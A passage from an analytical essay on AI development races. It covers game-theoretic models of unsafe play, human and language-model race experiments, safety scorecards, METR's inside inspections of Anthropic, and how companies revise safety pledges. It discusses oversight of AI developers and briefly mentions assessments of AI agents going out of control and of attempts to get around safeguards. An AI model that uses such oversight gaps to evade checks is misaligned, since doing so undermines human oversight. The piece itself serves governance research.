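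Outsiders may also find out that a team is cutting corners, with probability p_fo in each round of unsafe play. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) explains that customers then don't adopt the team's product because of safety concerns, so the team earns nothing from the market in that round. In the earlier notation, p_fo is the detection rate p, and the false-alarm rate is zero. The rejection is automatic in the model, not a decision anyone makes.

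The table gives a team's payoff for one round, before any prize or disaster.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| **Team plays unsafe** | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly set the benefit per round at b = 4, the cost of safety at c = 1 and the relative speed of unsafe development at s = 1.5. Against a safe rival, a safe developer then earns 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, while an unsafe developer that goes undetected earns 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4, a gain of 1.4. If outsiders detect unsafe play with probability p_fo, its expected payoff falls to 2.4(1 − p_fo), so p_fo must be at least about 58 percent to remove the gain.

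Against an unsafe rival, the required rate is only about 43 percent, because a safe team gets the whole market whenever customers reject the rival's product. Exposure is therefore a better deterrent when a safer competitor can take the customers.

Even a 43 percent detection rate would be hard for outsiders who can't see into the company to achieve. The required rate is high because the punishment lasts only one round. If customers never came back, a rate of only about 16 percent would be enough to deter the same temptation, according to the earlier formula with δ = 0.9 and no false alarms.

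### Short races and long races

Han and colleagues put these payoffs into a simulated population of 100 teams. Some teams always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams tend to adopt the strategies of those doing better, and occasionally try another at random, rather than working out which is best.

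In the short race, W is 100 and the prize is 10,000, so the prize is worth far more than the market. An unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100, which raises its prize per round from 100 to 150. The next table shows average payoffs per round, calculated from the model's formulas with a disaster risk of 0.6.

| | Outsiders never find out | Outsiders always find out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team, safe rival | 51.0 | 51.0 |
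| Unsafe team, safe rival | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Safe team, unsafe rival | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Unsafe team, unsafe rival | 30.8 | 30.0 |

A team earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, although both teams would earn more if both played safe. This barely changes even when unsafe play is certain to be detected.

Two unsafe teams do worse than two safe ones when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 here, but safe play spreads through the population only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between these thresholds, teams end up unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe. To derive the upper threshold, suppose half the teams are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages a quarter of the prize. An unsafe team averages three-quarters, gets it s times sooner, and keeps it with probability 1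 − p_r. The two do equally well when p_r = 1 − 1/(3s). With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 because a single unsafe team is enough to beat the safe ones.

Neither threshold depends on p_fo. In a supplement, Han and colleagues test a version of the model in which a team that is found out loses its market income for many rounds instead of one, and the results for short races stay the same.

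This result seems unfavorable to reputation, but it assumes that a team caught by outsiders can still collect the prize. If exposure could make the team lose the prize, then in the example above, about a one-in-six chance of that happening over the whole race would remove the gain from playing unsafe against a safe rival. That is less than 0.3 percent per round. So in a short race, whether anyone can keep an exposed developer from winning matters much more than whether customers leave it along the way. A government might be able to prevent it from winning, but subscribers probably couldn't.

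In the long race, W is a million and the prize adds only about 0.01 per round, so most income comes from the market and detection has a large effect. If outsiders never detect unsafe play, teams that always play safe displace unsafe ones only when the disaster risk exceeds 0.64. A detection rate of 30 percent lowers that threshold to 0.34, and at about 49 percent safe play spreads even without a risk of disaster. Shutting exposed teams out of the market for a large part of the race has the same effect as certain detection. This agrees with the earlier horizon formula.

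Rivals can also enforce safety in a long race. Conditionally safe teams displace unsafe ones once the disaster risk exceeds 0.25, even if outsiders never detect unsafe behavior, because an unsafe team can exploit them for only one round before they act unsafely too. In a short race, conditionally safe teams make no difference.

Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion deserves little weight here because they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. In one variant a disaster also hurts rival teams, but no variant includes harm to the public.

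Cimpeanu and colleagues change which teams compete with each other. Unsafe play becomes less common when a few teams have many rivals and most have few, but placing teams on a grid where all have the same number of neighbours changes little. The leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, which seems closer to the original model, so this result probably gives little reason to expect safer behaviour from them.

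### Adding a pledge

Teams in the basic model promise nothing, so an unsafe team isn't breaking its word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to the short race. Before racing, two teams can agree to play safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that agrees and then plays unsafe faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution. A team that refuses to commit can play unsafe without penalty.

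The sanction slows the offending team, in the main example from an unsafe team's speed of 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe team. If the rival imposes the sanction, the rival slows down too.

The population contains five strategies:

- Some teams commit and keep their word, but leave punishment to others.
- Some commit, keep their word and punish a partner that doesn't. If the other team won't commit, they play unsafe too.
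- Some commit and then play unsafe.
- Some refuse to commit and openly play unsafe.
- Some refuse to commit but play safe anyway.

The most successful strategy depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the openly unsafe teams take over, which in this model is also the best outcome for the teams as a group. At intermediate risk, where the basic model produces a dilemma, the teams that commit and punish do best. When the risk is high, teams play safe even without an agreement.

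A pledge therefore separates teams that openly take risks from those that lie about it, so that punishment can fall on the liars, whereas a blanket penalty for unsafe play hits both. But this works only if punishing slows the punisher only a little. If it slows the punisher as much as the offender, some false pledgers survive. With the paper's figures, a safe team would have to stop completely to slow a cheat to half speed.

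Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as an alternative, but they don't model it. The teams in their model also detect every violation, so imperfect monitoring is not a problem. Their pledge is a deal between two competitors, each of which loses the race if the other cheats. Most real safety pledges are promises to the public, and rivals have no particular role in enforcing them.

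### Adding users, regulators and journalists

Other models in this family include an audience that makes choices. In the model from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), users decide whether to adopt a product, developers decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

In the basic version, enforcement costs the regulator money and brings it nothing, so regulators always do better by neglecting it. Developers then have no reason to comply, however large the official penalty. But if users can see each regulator's reputation and refuse products overseen by a bad one, neglecting enforcement loses the regulator income, because its funding depends on adoption. If adoption brings the regulator 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, the result can be full trust, effective enforcement and safe development, but if enforcement costs 5, the scheme fails.

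Only the regulator's reputation matters in this model. Users' distrust affects the developer only indirectly, by keeping in place the regulator that can fine it. The model also assumes that users learn the regulator's reputation accurately and for free.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a developer's own reputation. Its model has no regulator. Users can adopt every product, reject every product, follow a free news source that guesses at random, or pay for one that investigates developers and is usually right.

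If every user followed the good source, a developer would earn more from safety whenever

cost of safety < (2 × accuracy − 1) × benefit of adoption

A source that is right 90 percent of the time flags 90 percent of unsafe developers and 10 percent of safe ones as unsafe. The term in brackets is therefore the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, as in the earlier formula. With an adoption benefit of 0.4 and a safety cost of 0.1, an accuracy above 62.5 percent would be enough.

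But some users stop following the good source because it costs money. Once most developers are safe, paying for information seems wasteful, and users begin adopting everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them until paying for information becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. *Trust or Check?* (2026) similarly defines trust as a reduction in monitoring. Its repeated game between users and developers suggests the same remedy, cheaper monitoring.

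In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, the outcome also depends on the starting mixture of strategies. They tried about 1.2 million mixtures, and 38.6 percent ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one example, the population keeps cycling if half the developers start out safe but collapses into this state if only 45 percent do. Simulated populations escape it when players sometimes try new strategies at random.

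A reputation for safety may therefore need a fair number of careful developers to get started, and somebody has to keep paying for scrutiny when nothing seems wrong. However, the model covers only harm to the product's own users. The paper opens with Google's search feature suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient, an error that anyone could see. Users have much less reason to pay for an investigation into whether a developer neglected a test for biological weapons. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) combines the two approaches and includes commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators.

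### People in the race

All of these results follow from assumed payoffs and ways of learning. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other participant.

The payoffs were the same as in the worked example with no chance of discovery. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. Safe play moved a player forward one step, and unsafe play moved a player forward one and a half steps. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

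The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after each later one, it had a 0.2 chance of ending. Races with this rule last nine rounds on average, and players never know which round will be the last. (The instructions said ten, an arithmetic slip that the paper acknowledges.)

The treatments differed only in the risk attached to unsafe play. A winner who had played unsafe in every round lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

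Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. But from the second round on, participants played unsafe 56 percent of the time in both treatments, with a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10 percent treatment, added later, the figure was 64 percent, about a third of a standard deviation higher. Participants' risk tolerance, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

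The prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Two players who are safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once and the other never responds, the unsafe player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent treatment, a single unsafe round carries only a 10 percent risk, so that player's expected payoff is about 99 points.

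The more interesting findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that when participants had just played safe, an unsafe move by their rival multiplied the odds that they would choose unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. The size of this effect is uncertain. In a model that allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses conventional statistical significance (p = 0.057).

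The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and stops being significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate changes direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that falling behind pushes people towards risk, though it may well do so, as some companies' remarks about competitive pressure suggest.

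### Language models in the same race

Experiments with hundreds of people take months and cost money, so researchers have tried using language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the two-player race with seven models and compared 60 players per model with 340 of the human participants. The table shows how often each group played unsafe in the first five rounds.

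| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano almost matches the human average, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human sample contained all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

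The models also differed from humans in what they responded to. In a statistical model predicting each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for humans but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. Punishment by a rival can't deter a player whose choices don't depend on what the rival does.

Instructions that described a model's imaginary executive as highly risk-seeking, instead of highly risk-averse, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated AI company could therefore look responsible or reckless mainly because of how the researcher described its executive.

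Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. The seven models would need similar tests before their choices could be treated as strategy. For now, these simulations are a poor substitute for experiments on people.

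### What the experiments leave out

In both experiments the rival sees every move, but there are no customers, investors, employees or regulators to reward a participant for playing safe or penalize one for playing unsafe. Participants also make no pledges, so an unsafe choice doesn't break a promise.

The experiments therefore test how players respond to temptation when they don't know how long the race will last. They provide limited evidence about how the race's expected length affects players, because every treatment used the same stopping rule. Comparing races with a 5 percent and a 40 percent chance of ending each round would show whether people take fewer risks when they expect more rounds to follow.

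Some simulations do include an audience. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play users, developers and regulators, and the users can base their trust on a regulator's reputation. As in Alalawi and colleagues' model, though, only the regulator has a public record, not the developer.

A direct test would add a third participant to the race experiment with human players. This person would see an unreliable report on each company's conduct and decide which company to buy from. The researchers could then vary how often the reports detect unsafe play and how often they mislabel safe play as unsafe. If safe play didn't increase as the reports became more accurate, even in long races where buyers' choices were worth more than the prize, that would be strong evidence against the reputational argument.

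## Scorecards and inspections: what outsiders can check

In practice, audiences already receive unreliable reports on AI developers' conduct. Some are scorecards, which researchers compile mostly from what the companies publish. Others are reports by inspectors, who examine a company's internal records with its permission. How well either kind of report helps enforce a pledge depends on how often it catches violations and how often it wrongly accuses a company that kept its pledge.

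### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) checked the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately searched for evidence on each company and indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

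OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had had only about five months to document anything. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 percent in the published abstract and 53.3 percent in the full text, while the company scores they list average 52.5 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. (One line of the results puts the average at 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

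A zero may only mean that a company published no evidence, so the eleven zeros are not proof that eleven companies broke their word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail could help thieves. The pledge to protect model weights hardly applied to a few signatories, which largely don't develop models and so have few weights to guard.

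A zero is weak evidence that a company broke its pledge. Suppose, for illustration, that half the companies protect their weights as promised, that one in five of those publishes enough to prove it, and that no company that broke the pledge can do so. A zero then lowers the probability that a company kept its pledge only from 50 to 44 percent. If audiences treated every zero as a breach, they would catch every company that broke the pledge (p = 1) but also wrongly blame 80 percent of those that kept it (q = 0.8). With the values used earlier (v = 1 and δ = 0.9), the largest temptation that reputation could deter would be about 0.22.

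A careful company could escape that suspicion by publishing more, as Wang and colleagues want companies to do. They point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing too much. The problem hardly arises for a promise to publish something, because a score of zero is then close to proof of a breach.

High scores can mislead too. The best result was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Fourteen companies got full marks, but many of them make no audio or image models and passed by default. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents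 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI passed every indicator on red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A scorecard that relies on company publications can't detect this. It also lets companies raise their scores by publishing more, without changing anything else.

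The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed how companies behaved. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but this reporting also helps companies sell their models.

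### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies' promises rather than their conduct. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve frameworks scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Companies could score much higher by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent.

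These scores measure how much outsiders can check in a framework. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause doesn't break that promise by continuing development, so outsiders have no violation to detect.

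The study also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless the company explains its changes. A company might drop a test because every new model passes it, so it no longer measures anything, or because the next model would fail. The new text could look the same in both cases. Punishing every revision would discourage companies from fixing bad rules, but accepting every revision would let them easily abandon their pledges.

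A public change log lets outsiders check part of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. On 19 October 2026 it reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. Anyone can confirm that the goal stayed the same and that the announcement came before the deadline. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the log doesn't help outsiders verify the result.

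### Whether the graders agree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, takes a broader approach, covering present-day harms and corporate governance as well as safety frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, published that July, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute gathered from public sources and a survey of the companies. Two of the columns below show the institute's overall grades, and the last shows the share of indicators met in Wang and colleagues' study.

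| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | White House indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | C | C | 77% |
| Meta | D | D+ | 67% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | not scored |
| xAI | D | F | not scored |
| DeepSeek | D | F | not scored |
| Mistral | not graded | F | not scored |

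The two scorecards rank the four companies they both cover in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. Anthropic also came first in the study of frameworks. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because all three assessments draw heavily on what the companies publish. A company that publishes long, detailed documents will tend to do well on each of them, whatever it does internally.

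The graders agree less about how good each company is. Anthropic got 80 percent for the White House commitments, 34 percent for its framework and a C+ overall. These results are compatible, since the first standard is low and the second is very high, but customers who each saw only one result could form very different impressions of the company.

It is hard to judge how closely the scorers within each study agreed. Wang and colleagues' two scorers gave the same initial score in 75.6 percent of cases. Since roughly half of the scores were ones, two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scorers were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The wording of the commitments was a main source of their disagreements, which they settled by discussion. The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so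 outsiders can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or gave grades as far apart as A and F.

### Whether grades change what companies do

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, and the study of frameworks likewise predicts that public grades will encourage improvement. So far there is little sign of improvement. Of the eight companies graded in both winter and summer, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same.

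Meta, the one that improved, had published a more detailed framework. But so had several other companies, and American and European legal deadlines were approaching. Those deadlines may well explain Meta's framework better than fear of another D does.

Anthropic's record fits the reputational argument less well. The company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, between the two editions, but its overall grade stayed at C+ and it remained in first place. The institute criticised the change and urged Anthropic to reverse it, but also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause. If audiences look mainly at the ranking, a company can weaken a pledge with little harm to its reputation when its rivals are doing the same.

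Grades may still influence companies, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Testing this would require similar companies of which only some were graded, or a grader that began publishing at a date unrelated to other influences on the companies' behavior. The closest evidence comes from a ranking of technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the ranking's 2018 edition that drew partly on interviews at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found that the ranking gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information, but this finding doesn't establish that the companies behaved any better.

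### Inspectors with inside access

An inspector can check things that a company hasn't published. METR has done more of this checking at AI companies than most organizations have, and the terms of its access have varied.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies held back nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

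Inspection has had at least one visible effect on what a company was willing to publish. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. It found that even with those changes, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This is more direct evidence of influence than any of the scorecards provides, though it concerns the quality of an argument rather than the company's conduct.

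Anthropic published its next risk report in August, and an October review of another part of it was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. A right of veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers never see blocked reviews. If companies tend to block damning reviews, the favourable ones that are published are weaker evidence.

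METR's largest inspection of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff examined internal benchmark scores and records of training, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

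METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

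Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable concern when companies are racing each other, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. Readers couldn't tell the difference, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

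An inspection partly replaces trust in the developer with trust in the inspector, who has incentives too. METR needs AI companies to invite it back, but it would lose its value to everyone if it became known for going easy on them. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public suggests that it takes this risk seriously. But an inspector who works from records supplied by the company would struggle to detect determined deception.

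### A threshold at a factor of two

One of METR's main findings concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is crossed if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Crossing it isn't a breach. But when a company pledges to act if a threshold is crossed, outsiders need to know when that has happened before they can check whether the company kept its pledge.

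According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

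METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No scorecard could have detected this understatement, because detecting it required comparing a published document with an unpublished one.

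The central estimate was just below 2, so publicly describing it as less than 2 was not exactly false, but the public text left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was.

METR's own estimate shows why such a threshold is hard to enforce. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. On one set of benchmarks, the main estimate was 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. If the pace doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just under the threshold.

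A company that wants to avoid crossing such a threshold can choose the analysis that gives 1.8, but an honest company might report the same number, so people can't tell from the public statement which kind of company made it. Companies would have less freedom to choose a favorable analysis if the threshold depended on something easier to observe, such as whether a model can complete a specified task without help.

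People with access to similar evidence read the threshold differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. By then, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" cross it. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model hadn't met the threshold, though it wasn't sure. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

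The second statement came five days after METR published its findings, so the inspection may have prompted it. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company can face lawsuits if its prospectus leaves out something important. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, or whether Anthropic would have made the same decision anyway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its contents an "updated threshold" for the automation of AI research among the revisions since the previous report. To judge whether the company kept its pledge, an outsider therefore has to establish which wording applied when, as well as how fast the research was going.

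### How late the news arrives

The formulas assumed that audiences learn of a breach in time to react in the next period, but in practice the news can take much longer. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its safeguards had been missing from some uses of its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's publication date as 14 August, about fifteen months after the lapse began and four months after it ended.

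*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so much of that delay had nothing to do with secrecy. Even honest employees and outside inspectors can't report a failure that is missing from the company's records. Fear for its reputation can't stop a company from making a mistake it doesn't know about, but it can give the company a reason to look for mistakes.

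Delay also weakens deterrence when a breach is deliberate. Suppose every breach eventually comes to light, but d periods later than in the case of perfect monitoring. A developer that has broken its pledge once will be exposed whatever it does next, so it may as well continue until then. It gains g in each of the d + 1 periods before its audiences react, and loses v in every period afterwards. Keeping the pledge is at least as good if

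g ≤ δᵈ⁺¹v/(1−δᵈ⁺¹)

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, a delay of three periods reduces the largest temptation that reputation can deter from 9 to 1.91. If the race also has a 30 percent chance of ending in each period, the same delay reduces the limit from 1.70 to 0.19. Even certain exposure then deters very little, because the race will probably be over before anyone finds out.

Regular reports limit the delay but don't remove it. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it appeared, and the previous one had come out in February. The August report also revealed an internal model that Anthropic didn't plan to release, which someone who followed only product launches wouldn't have known about. By contrast, METR's large inspection ended on 29 October and its findings were public a week later.

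Whether companies keep making such disclosures depends partly on how people react to them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company after its disclosures. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to admit to them all. His opinion rests on the assumption that the company hadn't left out the worst. The Next Web, by contrast, ran a headline about missing bioweapon filters. Like the honest mechanic who avoids replacing engines, a company that expects more headlines of that kind has a reason to disclose less.

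### Which breaches would come to light

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely a breach of each kind of pledge is to become public within about one period. No one has measured these rates.

| Pledge | What could expose a breach | From outside | With inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or model report | Anyone looking for the document | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Pay outsiders who report flaws in models | The published terms of the programme | High | High |
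| Test thoroughly before release | A leak, or the test records | Low | Fairly high |
| Admit that a threshold has been crossed | A comparison of internal and public figures | Near zero | Fairly high if the threshold is clear |
| Protect model weights | A theft, or a security audit | Near zero | Moderate, if the inspector examines security |
| Pause internal training or use | A leak, or records of computing power and staff access | Near zero | Fairly high |

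The pledge to pay for reports of flaws shows that a visible breach may still be hard to punish. Transformer reported that OpenAI's programme excluded flaws in its models, even though the commitment covered them. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as ways around a model's safeguards. Anyone could read the programmes' terms, but the commitment was so vague that the companies could plausibly claim to have kept it.

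Inside access would help most with checking pledges to pause, because a company can hardly conduct a training run without leaving records. METR has already used some relevant records, and according to Brinsa, the dates when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees were among the most useful. An inspector who routinely received those dates could tell whether a company had started using a model internally before its safeguards were ready.

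So far, companies decide whether to admit an inspector and what the inspector may publish. A developer that expects to break a pledge can decline to be inspected. Refusing could damage its reputation, but only if audiences come to expect an inspection and treat the lack of one as a bad sign.

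## Comparing versions of the same pledge

In the formulas so far, a developer facing a strong temptation either keeps its pledge or breaks it. In practice, it can also rewrite the pledge. Rewriting is usually not a violation, since frameworks commonly provide for periodic updates, according to METR.

### How rewriting limits deterrence

Suppose v = 1 and δ = 0.9, as before, and outsiders detect every breach and never forgive one. A breach then costs the developer 9 in lost trust. Suppose audiences react more mildly to a weaker text, withdrawing their trust for two periods and then restoring it. Rewriting then costs 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A developer with a temptation of 5 won't break its pledge, but it will rewrite it. Reputation protects the pledge only if

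g ≤ the smaller of the cost of a breach and the cost of a rewrite

If audiences notice only 30 percent of rewrites, the expected loss from rewriting falls to about 0.51. The table shows the largest temptation that reputation can outweigh, assuming no false alarms.

| Breaches detected | Rewriting impossible | Every rewrite noticed | 30% of rewrites noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.00 | 1.71 | 0.51 |
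| 30% | 2.70 | 1.71 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Once rewriting a pledge would hurt a developer less than secretly breaking it, catching more breaches gives the developer no further reason to keep the pledge. When outsiders detect few breaches, secretly breaking the pledge may hurt the developer less than openly rewriting it. Rewriting therefore matters most for pledges that outsiders can check.

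It is uncertain how much more mildly real audiences react. The Future of Life Institute didn't lower Anthropic's grade for dropping its pause pledge, but GovAI reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments. GovAI's researchers were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied the new policy.

Rewriting a pledge also takes effort inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on the new policy. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he first pushed for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly urged people to hold the company to its thresholds, and regarded the rewrite as a broken promise even though the policy had always allowed revisions.

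### Measuring silent revision

Audiences can punish a company for rewriting a pledge only if they know about the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many changes companies disclose when they revise their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had compared versions for two companies, but Zhu collected the public versions from all twelve developers that had published a framework. Seven of them had issued more than one labelled version, for a total of 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

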